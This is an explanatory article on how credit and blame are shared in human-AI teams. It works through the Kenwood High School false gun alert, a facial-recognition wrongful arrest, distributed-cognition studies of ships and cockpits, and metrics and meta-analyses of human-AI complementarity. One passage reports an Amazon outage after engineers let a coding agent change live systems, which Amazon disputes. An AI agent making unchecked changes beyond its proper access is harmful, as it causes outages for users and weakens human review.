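# Attributing success and failure in human-AI teams

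## What it means to credit or blame a human-AI team

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that produce a result together, such as a diagnosis, a piece of software or a decision to send police to a school. Attribution means determining how much credit each member deserves when the result is good, and who must account for it when it is bad. Psychologists and computer scientists measure how well such teams perform, while philosophers and lawyers study causes and responsibility. In everyday speech, people combine these issues in a single question, "whose failure was it?" A case from an American school shows how many separate questions that involves.

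On the evening of October 20, 2025, a 16-year-old was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's software, which searches school camera footage for firearms, flagged him. It put the probability of a gun at 90 percent, according to a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring staff then reviewed the alert and forwarded it to school officials and police. A timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) covers the next twenty minutes. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local precinct, and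 the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. According to the complaint, as recounted in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the officers had not seen the cancellation. They approached with guns drawn, handcuffed all four boys and found no weapon.

### Three questions in one

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, looked into the system after the incident, and its figures help show what each member of this team adds on average. According to those figures, which Matthews reports, Omnilert's monitoring stage discarded 96 percent of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that still reached the school system over two years, fewer than 1 percent called for the police. Most of the filtering that keeps false alarms from the police therefore happens after the software's first pass. Some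 of the alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look, so the software was not wrong 99 times in 100. The figures also cover only alarms, so they leave out any gun the software fails to notice. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville high school is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software missed the gun, which no court has yet established.

Averages do not show what caused the events of October 20. The three officials who cancelled the alert were right, but their decision made no difference. The principal would have had nothing to report without the software's alert, and the cancellation would have stood if the principal had not called. The screen layout, the distribution list and the training programme were arguably causes too. The inspector general found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video, and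 that zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the cancellation message, as The Banner reported in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the notification. The school system told investigators that it had trained its principals in person, but it produced no attendance logs.

Another question is who is answerable, meaning who may rightly be asked to explain, be blamed or pay. Under the district's rule, only its safety department validates or cancels alerts, and other staff receive them for awareness. The students are suing the school system, the school board, the principal, a school safety officer, the police department and Omnilert. Omnilert has maintained that its system operated as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it on for human review. That describes how the system normally behaves, whereas the students' complaint is about who should pay for what happened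 on one evening.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats responsibility as a relation between an actor and an occurrence, and holds that an AI system cannot be morally or legally responsible for anything. Even among people and organisations, the one answerable for an outcome may not be the one that caused it. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the technical evidence to reconstruct how it came about.

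### How people and AI systems share the work

What a person can fairly expect of each member depends on how the team divides its labour. Four arrangements are common, and working systems often mix them.

In the first, the AI advises and the human decides. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted the experiments in 53 papers by how the team worked. The largest group, 18 studies or about a third, had one AI assisting one human who alone could make the final decision. Other groups included teams of three or more that form for one mission, and pairs who must take turns because neither can finish the task alone. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one type apply to another, although the field uses the same name for all of them. When the AI only advises, the human remains accountable for the final decision, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity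 in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes.

A police investigation in North Dakota shows how a system's advice can be misunderstood as it is passed to the person who uses it. *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (MPR News, 2026) reports that police in West Fargo ran the photographs on fake identity cards through facial recognition software, which linked them to a Tennessee woman. Detectives in neighbouring Fargo followed up the lead, wrongly assuming that their colleagues had also submitted surveillance photographs of the suspect. The woman spent more than five months in custody and is now suing the city and a detective (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). The software may have matched the face correctly, but the face on a fake card need not belong to the person who carries it, and the detectives did not know that the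 match was based only on the card photographs.

In another arrangement, a rule decides whether to use the AI's answer or the human's in each case. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested several such rules, called routers, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. One router uses the human's answer whenever the AI's confidence falls below a set threshold. In their experiment, the human and the AI had both answered every case before the router chose between their answers. In daily use, a router can run first so that only one of them has to answer each case.

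In other teams, the AI acts and the human reviews. Programmers increasingly work this way with coding agents, which change software themselves instead of suggesting changes. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let the company's Kiro coding tool make changes. Amazon rejects that account. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It nevertheless added mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can only do damage that somebody's settings permit. The wording still matters to Amazon. Fortune also describes internal documents that first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before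 the meeting about those incidents.

Finally, an AI may help a human judge another AI's output. In one set-up that Shi and colleagues tried, a rater answered questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. A language model offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose one. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that raters would not simply defer to its top answer. In such a team, the AI under review can fail, and so can the AI helping the rater.

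### How researchers score a team

To score anybody's verdicts, a researcher needs the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match it. At Kenwood, a search of four boys and their backpacks supplied the ground truth within minutes. Establishing whether a chatbot deceived its user is seldom so easy. Shi and colleagues accepted a set of test cases only if at least 90 percent of its labels were accurate and were backed by experts or a curated answer key. They rejected some sets because the labels came from unvalidated AI judges. Even at their threshold, one label in ten could be wrong, and a judge that correctly answered every question with two possible answers would then score only 90 percent.

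Once the ground truth is known, the researcher tests the human alone and the AI alone (component tests), then the two together (a joint test). *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) used all three conditions on a stock-ordering task, with the same customer demand and stock arrivals in each. The team averaged 0.534 on the study's performance score, against 0.484 for the better of the human-only and AI-only conditions. A team shows complementarity when it outperforms its better member, as this one did, and augmentation, a weaker result, when it outperforms the human but not the AI.

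People described as working "alone" in such studies may still have help from other software. In the inventory experiment, the human-only participants lacked the language model but still had the output of a conventional ordering algorithm. The same person also cannot judge the same case with a fresh mind both with and without help, so researchers either compare different people or record a first answer before showing the AI's. Both methods have drawbacks. Shi and colleagues compared ratings collected with and without help, but they describe the differences as observational and do not claim that the help caused them.

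Oversight, the checking of an AI's work, differs from most jobs, where a good result is good whoever thought of it. An oversight team produces a verdict on what an AI has done, and a human reviewer is useful mainly where the AI would otherwise go wrong. A reviewer who copied every verdict of an accurate AI judge would match its accuracy but catch none of its mistakes. The consequences of errors also last longer in oversight, because developers train AI systems on human judgements of their outputs. Shi and colleagues warn that an error a reviewer lets through can end up in the behaviour of the system under review.

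### An invented example

An invented example with numbers makes the terms easier to follow. A chatbot has written 1,000 outputs, 500 safe and 500 unsafe. An AI judge and a human judge first work separately, each giving every output a verdict of safe or unsafe. Then they work together, and the human sees the AI's verdict before making the final decision.

| Who is right when judging alone | Outputs | Team right | Team wrong |
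|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Only the human | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 220 |

Working alone, the AI is right on 600 + 200 = 800 outputs and the human on 600 + 100 = 700. The opportunity, the share of cases in which only the human is right, is 10 percent. The risk, the share in which only the AI is right, is 20 percent. A hypothetical oracle that picks the right answer whenever either judge has it would score 900, the maximum for any method that only chooses between the two answers. People and machines that exchange information can sometimes do better, because they may reach an answer neither had proposed, but in this example the team corrects none of the 100 outputs that both judges got wrong.

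Together, the human and the AI score 780. The team beats the human by 80 and loses to the AI by 20, so it shows augmentation without complementarity. Compared with working alone, the human gains 150 correct outputs where only the AI had been right and loses 70 where only the human had been right.

The picture changes when the outputs are split by whether the AI was right:

| | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
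|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 1,000 outputs | 70% | 80% | 78% |
| The 800 the AI gets right | 75% | 100% | 93.75% |
| The 200 the AI gets wrong | 50% | 0% | 15% |

The bottom row shows the correction rate, which is the share of the cases the AI gets wrong that the human gets right. The human gets 100 of those 200 cases right when working alone and 30 when shown the AI's verdict. The correction rate falls from 50 to 15 percent, even though the human's overall accuracy rises from 70 to 78 percent.

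Reliance, how far the final answer follows the AI's, can be calculated from the same counts. The human and the AI agree on 700 outputs when they judge separately, but the final verdict matches the AI's on 920 when they work together. The human accepted 170 of the AI's wrong verdicts, which is over-reliance, and rejected 50 of its right ones, which is under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, might explain the 170, but so might a sensible belief that the AI is usually the better judge. Nobody could tell which from the counts alone.

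Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error each judge makes. A judge who called everything safe would score 500 here and catch no unsafe outputs. The team's 220 errors could be mostly false alarms, like the one at Kenwood, or mostly misses, like the one alleged in Nashville, and the team would still score 780.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the correction rate in a real study. They had three raters judge each of 3,957 items and took the most common answer. In one condition, a model split the task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy was 64.5 percent with this help and 62.5 percent without it. On the items that Google's Gemini model got wrong when it worked alone, the raters were right 21.8 percent of the time with help and 36.2 percent without it.

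## Treating the human and the AI as one system

In the invented example, the human's correction rate fell sharply once the human could see the AI's verdicts, although neither the human nor the AI had become worse at the task. The drop came from the way they worked together. Because of effects like this, some researchers since the 1980s have studied people, machines and the links between them as one joint system. Much of their evidence comes from ships and airliners, whose instruments were far simpler than today's AI.

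### Navigating a ship

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Edwin Hutchins (1995) treats the navigation team on a ship's bridge as a single computing system. Researchers who follow this approach, called distributed cognition, look for memory, reasoning and decision making between people and in their tools, as well as inside heads.

Near land, a Navy team fixes the ship's position every few minutes. Observers sight landmarks through a telescopic sight and report each bearing, a direction in degrees, as three digits. The plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. Two lines are enough for a position, but the team always draws three, which form a small triangle where they cross. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that a mistake in any bearing makes the triangle larger, so the plotter can see that something is wrong without suspecting anybody. The observers often miss such mistakes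 because they can read digits off a scale without thinking about where the line will fall.

Seifert and Hutchins watched teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams caught and corrected virtually every mistake themselves. Testing each sailor alone would have made the team look unreliable, and checking only its final positions would have hidden how much correcting went on. The paper gives no error counts, so readers can't tell how much each safeguard contributed.

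Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the work without doing any of it. A human who reviews an AI's output has a similar role. Navy navigators start with the simplest job and move up along the path the data takes, so the person who spots an error has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. A person reviewing an AI has never done the job the way the AI does it, so the cause of an error is harder to guess.

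### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), applied the same approach to the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner. Wings shaped for fast flight cannot hold a plane up at low speed, so before landing the crew extends slats and flaps, movable panels that enlarge the wing. Each setting has its own minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. The crew therefore needs a fresh set of numbers on every flight, and needs them when it is busiest. One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. The work goes like this:

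1. The fuel panel displays the plane's current weight, 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's illustration.
2. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying takes a booklet of speed cards, turns to the card for 122,000 pounds and posts it where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with only the slats out, and lower speeds for each further flap setting. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128 knots.
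3. The same pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot slides four markers, or "speed bugs", to 227, 177, 152 and 128 on the rim of a separate airspeed dial.
4. As the plane slows, the needle moves towards a marker. When it gets close, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the flap handle.
5. On the final approach, both pilots compare their markers with each other's and with the card. An orange marker shows the target speed, and the pilot not flying calls out any departure of more than five knots.

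The printed card shows which speeds go with each weight, the markers show the speeds for this landing, and the pilots know from training what each marker means. Neither pilot has to remember all the speeds, though either may remember some. Hutchins calls this process the cockpit's memory, a description that doesn't depend on the cockpit being conscious, because the crew stores information in the cockpit and later uses it to guide action.

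He also rejects the usual description of the markers as memory aids, because they change the pilot's task rather than improve the pilot's memory. Instead of recalling a number, reading the dial and comparing the two, the pilot only has to see whether the needle is near a marker. Pilots also found a use for the orange marker that its designers had not planned. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the plane is within five knots of the target.

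The many copies of each speed protect the crew against some errors more than others. If one pilot misplaces a marker, the two dials disagree, but if the crew picks the wrong card, both dials show the same wrong speeds. The crew can catch this second error by comparing the weight printed on the card with the weight on the fuel panel, a few inches above it.

Hutchins observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit and never saw a crew fail to set its approach speeds. But his account of normal practice is deliberately simplified, and he did not compare crews with and without markers. He therefore explains how the work gets done, but not how much safer the markers make it. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that this approach improves on studies of individual pilots but still falls short of describing the whole cockpit.

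### Why a machine cannot simply take over one function

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with complex machines, reached a similar view from a design perspective. They call the human and the machine together a "joint cognitive system". In *Cognitive systems*, a review of their two books on the subject, Bade (2008) reports that such a system is distinguished by "co-agency", meaning that the person and the machine act on the world together rather than merely exchange messages.

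In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagines a computer consultant whose builders judge it by how often its answers are right. The user feeds it data, receives an answer, and accepts or overrides it. This gives the user the hard job of catching the machine's wrong answers, but no means of doing it. Woods cites theoretical analyses of an automatic detector paired with a human who checks its alarms. The pair can do significantly better or worse than the detector alone, depending mainly on how readily the detector raises an alarm and how busy the human is.

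Designers had long divided work using lists of what people do better and what machines do better, the first of which dates from 1951. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "Men-Are-Better-At/Machines-Are-Better-At"), Dekker and Woods (2002) object that such lists treat the human's share as fixed. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. According to Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Substitution Myth*, Woods and Hollnagel coined the term "substitution myth" for the mistaken assumption that a machine can replace a person and leave everything else unchanged.

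Woods quotes an example from integrated circuit design in which a program lays out the wiring, fails to place the last five wires and leaves them to an engineer. These are a tiny share of the wiring, but the engineer does not know why the program put the other wires where it did, and so has to think through the whole problem from the beginning. *On Your Watch*, a study of the grounding of the ship Royal Majesty, adds that automation can delay both the consequences of an error and the chance to notice it.

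Some replacements may change the remaining work too little to matter. Woods accepts that a fully automatic system may be the right choice in a dangerous environment. The criticism is strongest where a person must still step in when the machine fails, as human overseers of AI must.

### Where the mind ends is a separate question

Readers sometimes confuse these ideas with the extended mind thesis, which is about what belongs to a person's mind. The main example in *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, and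 that part of his mind is therefore in the notebook.

They do not count everything a person consults as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without it, can get at it easily and automatically accepts what he finds there. Someone who reviews an AI's verdicts properly does not accept them automatically, so by this standard the AI is not part of the reviewer's mind. The two still reach a final verdict together, and a researcher can score it. Even if the extended mind thesis is true, a researcher would have to test Otto and his notebook to learn how well they find museums. A person can therefore reject the thesis and still hold that joint systems are the right thing to test.

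### The argument for testing the whole

The case for joint testing has three premises:

1. A team's performance depends on how its members interact: who sees what, in what order, and what each can do about it.
2. That interaction is a property of neither the human nor the AI, so a test of one of them alone does not measure it.
3. The evaluator wants to know how well the team will perform.

It follows that the evaluator should test the joint system.

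The invented example shows how much the first premise can matter. With the same two judges and the same component scores, the oracle scores 900, while an arrangement that always picked the wrong judge when the two disagreed would score only 600.

The orange marker illustrates the second premise. Its width is a physical feature of the dial, but it serves as a five-knot gauge only when a pilot reads the dial that way. The engineering specification did not even give the width of the marker's base.

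The second premise is easy to overstate, because a property of the whole system may still be predictable from its parts. The combined weight of two suitcases, for example, is a property of neither suitcase, but it is just the sum of their weights. Hutchins makes the stronger claim that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing the individuals. But he links those properties to how the group is organised, so someone who also knew the organisation might predict them better. He explored this by simulating groups of small neural networks that communicate, and found that more communication is not always better. Experiments are needed to determine whether component tests predict joint results well enough to replace joint tests.

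The third premise does not always hold either. A hospital hiring a radiologist, or a company choosing a model for fifty different uses, has good reason to care how that person or model performs alone. Testing whether a team shows complementarity also requires testing each component separately.

### Objections to the joint system

If a team includes everything that affects its performance, it includes the vendor, the employer and the person who trained the reviewer, as well as the human and the AI. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) accepts that the scope of a system depends on what one studies. In aviation, it might be the crew's work during taxiing, one whole flight, or every take-off of one aircraft type in a month. Hutchins (2001), in *Cognition, Distributed*, repeats Gregory Bateson's advice to draw the boundary so that it leaves nothing inexplicable, which usually means putting it where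 little information crosses.

That rule of thumb would mislead at Kenwood High School. If the students' account is right, the link between the safety officials and the police failed because too little information passed along it. A boundary drawn where little information flowed would cut out that link. Bateson's advice is the better guide, and it makes the boundary depend on the question. A researcher who wants to find out how often the software mistakes harmless objects for guns needs only the software and some footage. A researcher who wants to find out how often police end up confronting an unarmed pupil must also include the monitoring staff, the school officials, the principal and the police. The vendor belongs inside the system when its own staff review alerts, as Omnilert's do.

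This leaves room for abuse, because the boundary can be drawn to exclude a failure. Omnilert's defence that its system operated as designed makes sense if the system ends where human review begins. Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the boundary before they see the results. They may also need a wider boundary than usual. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that current models tend to be based on one person working with one machine, while emergencies such as wildfires involve many teams and many technologies.

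Another objection comes from the debate over the extended mind. Something can influence a process without being part of it. Coffee may help Otto think, but no one would call it part of his thinking, and his notebook may be no different. Some philosophers try to settle the question by asking whether a thing has meaning in its own right, as a thought supposedly does, or gets it from readers, as ink on paper does. In a doctoral thesis on the debate, O'Regan concludes that this test cannot settle it and that the debate has stagnated.

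An evaluator does not have to decide whether an AI forms part of a reviewer's thinking, because the AI's verdict can change the reviewer's answer either way. Similarly, a car's braking distance depends on the road, so a tester records how wet it was but does not have to decide whether the road is part of the car.

The last objection is that nobody can punish or retrain a system as they would a person. The objection is weak on retraining, because an employer can change what the reviewer sees first, rewrite the procedure, replace the model or train the reviewer, and then run the joint test again. Seifert and Hutchins observed that navigation teams improve even without such a plan, because novices learn from hearing other people's mistakes corrected. But the objection is right about punishment, because a reviewer and a language model have no shared money or conscience, so any penalty for the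 pair would fall on the reviewer, the employer or the vendor.

### Measuring the pair without blaming the pair

That objection counts against joint testing only if whatever an evaluator measures must also take the blame. But a joint system can produce a failure without being to blame for it. Ice and a driver can cause a crash together, for example, and nobody blames the ice. Companies are also systems of people and machines, and courts do make them pay, but the law has given companies property, duties and officers who speak for them. A reviewer and a model do not acquire these by working together.

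From the start, Woods wanted designers to evaluate the human and the machine together, but he assumed that the human remains responsible for the outcome. He also saw that this can be unfair. If users can only accept or reject the machine's answer, and wrongly overriding it would have serious consequences for them, they may stop overriding it whatever the circumstances. They are then responsible for the outcome without having any real authority over it.

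Measuring the human and the AI together can therefore help to assign blame. In the invented example, the human reviewer missed 170 of the AI's 200 mistakes. An employer who knew this and kept the arrangement should have expected more mistakes to get through, which is a reason to blame the employer more and the reviewer less. A reviewer who skipped a required check would still be at fault.

Hollnagel went further in a 1983 conference paper that Bade quotes, saying that "human error", unlike decision making, does not refer to anything observable. Even if he is right, and calling something an error is always a judgement, people still have to make such judgements when someone is hurt. They may find that no one deserves the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, or that only some of those involved do. A joint test would rightly count the evening at Kenwood as a failure of the whole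 system, even though that system included the three people who cancelled the alert.

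## When a team does better than its better member

A joint test gives an employer a score for the whole team, but the score means little without a comparison. The invented team's 78 percent is better than the human's 70 but worse than the AI's 80, so it counts as augmentation but not as complementarity, which some researchers call synergy.

Many studies compare the team only with the human working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that the few studies that measure how well people perform with generative AI tend to report results for the human alone and the team, but not for the AI alone. Such a study can show that people did better with the AI's help, but not whether the AI would have done better still by itself.

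### How much two judges can gain from each other

Suppose that in every case someone has to choose between the human's finished answer and the AI's. Shi and colleagues give formulas for how much this choice could achieve. If Ω stands for the opportunity (only the human is right), R for the risk (only the AI is right) and b for the share of cases in which both are right, then:

- accuracy of the human alone = b + Ω
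- accuracy of the AI alone = b + R
- accuracy of the oracle = b + Ω + R

The oracle therefore beats the AI by Ω and the human by R. When the AI is the better member, R is larger than Ω, and the oracle's lead over the better member is Ω. When the human is the better member, Ω is larger and the lead is R. In both cases the lead is the smaller of the two numbers:

- greatest possible gain over the better member = min(Ω, R)

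In the invented example, where the opportunity is 10 percent and the risk is 20 percent, a team that always chose correctly between its members' answers would score 10 percentage points higher than the AI alone. The risk doesn't add to that gain, because the AI already gets those cases right.

A real team gains less than the oracle because it misses some of its opportunities and also spoils some answers that the AI had right. The invented team took 30 of its 100 opportunities and spoiled 50 of the 200 cases at risk, so it went from the AI's 800 correct outputs to 780. Each output is either safe or unsafe, so the human and the AI disagree on exactly 300 outputs, and the human is right about only 100 of those. Overriding the AI on a random selection of these 300 would, on average, spoil two correct answers for each error it fixed. The team therefore needs some sign of when to believe the human.

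How much a team can improve on its better member depends on how far the members' errors overlap. The AI is wrong on 20 percent of the outputs and the human on 30 percent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 6 percent, but both are wrong on 10 percent. The difference, 0.04, is the covariance of their errors. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, 0.40 and 0.46, gives a correlation of about 0.22, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The next table keeps the human's accuracy at 70 percent and the AI's at 80 percent, and changes only the overlap.

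| Outputs that both get wrong | Opportunity | Risk | Oracle | Greatest gain over the AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (no shared errors) | 20% | 30% | 100% | 20 points |
| 60 (unrelated errors) | 14% | 24% | 94% | 14 points |
| 100 (the invented example) | 10% | 20% | 90% | 10 points |
| 200 (the human misses all that the AI misses) | 0% | 10% | 80% | 0 points |

Equal scores don't guarantee complementarity either. Suppose two judges are each right on 800 of 1,000 outputs. If they fail on the same 200, choosing between them gains nothing, but if they fail on different ones, an oracle that always picked the correct judge would score 100 percent. The scores do limit the gain, which can't exceed the better member's error rate. If an AI is right 98 percent of the time, a human can add at most 2 percentage points, however differently the human thinks.

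### Reaching an answer that neither member had

This ceiling applies only to teams that pick one of two finished answers. If a human values a house at $300,000, an AI values it at $360,000 and it sells for $330,000, each estimate is off by $30,000, but their average is exactly right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* mentions such averaging, and adds that when many answers are possible, a discussion may lead the team to one that neither member first proposed.

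Combining evidence can change even a yes-or-no decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the people who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. Among a million people, 1,000 are ill. The doctor flags 700 of them but also 9,990 healthy people, so a patient the doctor flags has only a 6.5 percent chance of being ill. The same is true of a patient the AI flags. If the two work from different evidence, so that their mistakes are unrelated, both flag 490 of the ill and only about 100 of the healthy. A patient with both flags then has an 83.1 percent chance of being ill.

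Suppose the hospital treats people only when their chance of illness is above 50 percent. Neither the doctor nor the AI would treat anyone alone. An oracle choosing between their decisions would treat nobody either, because both decisions are always to refuse. Together, the doctor and the AI would treat 490 people who need treatment, along with the 100 who do not.

The example works because the doctor and the AI have different information. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. An AI that detects the same features in an X-ray as the radiologist may score well in a component test and still add almost nothing. A new version can also score higher by getting better at detecting those same features, so the improvement doesn't always help the team.

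In their model, a person who knew exactly how reliable each source was, and how much the two overlapped, could never do worse on average after seeing the AI's answer, because they could always ignore it. Under this model, when real people do worse with help than without it, the cause is how they use the help, for instance by counting the same clue twice.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues ran the largest test of whether teams achieve complementarity in practice. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tried several set-ups or measures.

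They converted each result to Hedges' g so that they could compare tasks as different as pricing houses and classifying images. Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores, divided by the typical spread of individual scores and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative number means the team did worse than whatever the researchers compared it with.

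| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, the teams showed augmentation but not complementarity. An employer concerned only with performance would have done better to use the stronger member alone. The gain over humans alone may be somewhat inflated, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better member.

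In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. Only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to establish that those teams beat their better member, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the human chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned each member a separate part of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

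Whether a team beat its better member depended heavily on which member was stronger. One research group in the sample used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and the humans alone 55 percent. The team was right 69 percent of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but the humans scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its help.

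Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI over themselves. Another possibility is that people give their own opinion some weight regardless of how accurate it is, which would lower the performance of a team whose human is weak at the task. This could explain the hotel review result, but not how the bird-watchers' team beat both of its members. For that, people would have to follow the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The meta-analysis did not test either explanation.

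Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answer and having it display its confidence, made no significant difference on average. Almost 98 percent of the variation among the results came from real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, and most of the reasons for those differences remain unknown. The average of −0.23 is therefore not a reliable forecast for a particular team.

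The experiments were published by June 2023, so they also predate present AI models. About 85 percent of the effect sizes concerned choices from a fixed list rather than the open-ended work that people now give to chatbots. If the pattern in the table holds, stronger models could make complementarity rarer on decision tasks, because the AI will more often be the better member.

Somewhat newer evidence supports this. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed a data set in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised the workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points. But GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the workers it helped, while workers helped by Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone. The teams with the weaker model therefore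 came closer to complementarity, though that is no reason to prefer that model. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have since surpassed them.

### Feedback and the chance to learn

People can only learn when to trust an AI by finding out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers to see how many gave participants that chance. Only 10 provided outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after they have decided. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and without learning how they had done.

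Berger and colleagues then estimated how teams compared with their better member in studies with and without feedback, and looked separately at studies in which the AI explained its answers.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Estimated g | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
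| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Among the studies with explanations, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Among those without explanations, it made no clear difference. A sensible reason has been proposed for this. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out how the cases turned out.

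The intervals are wide, however, and only the negative estimate, for explanations without feedback, is clearly different from zero. The most encouraging estimate, 0.30, rests on 24 effect sizes from four studies, and its interval includes a small loss. Explanations without feedback were therefore associated with poor results, but it is too early to conclude that explanations with feedback produce complementarity.

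Berger and colleagues warn that their result is correlational. None of the 74 studies deliberately gave feedback to some participants and not others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The researchers repeated the analysis controlling for the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 versions. This supports the result but can't rule out a difference that nobody recorded. In three studies that had published case-by-case data, they also found that people moved towards the better-performing AI over time, provided they had useful signals to learn from. Most studies report only an average over all cases, which would partly hide any late improvement, so the benefit of learning could be larger than estimated.

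Feedback is also easier to give in a laboratory, where the experimenter has the answers, than at work, where the answer may arrive months later or never. Chatbots may not solve this problem. In Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, says that chatbots could make it easier to provide personal explanations, but that their answers may be wrong and so do not count as independent feedback.

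### Pooling answers without any discussion

An organisation can collect the person's and the AI's answers separately and combine them by a fixed rule, instead of teaching the person when to trust the AI. Nobody then has to decide whom to believe in a particular case. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right almost 90 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80 percent of the time.

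The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of such pooling. The researchers compared more than 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five AI models made from more than 2,100 written case descriptions, for which the correct diagnoses were known. They then simulated groups made up of humans, AI models, or both. Groups of AI models did better on average than 85 percent of the human diagnosticians. Adding people to these groups still helped, because the humans often knew the right diagnosis when the AI models failed. Adding a single AI model to a group of humans also raised accuracy substantially, and groups with several humans and several models were the most accurate.

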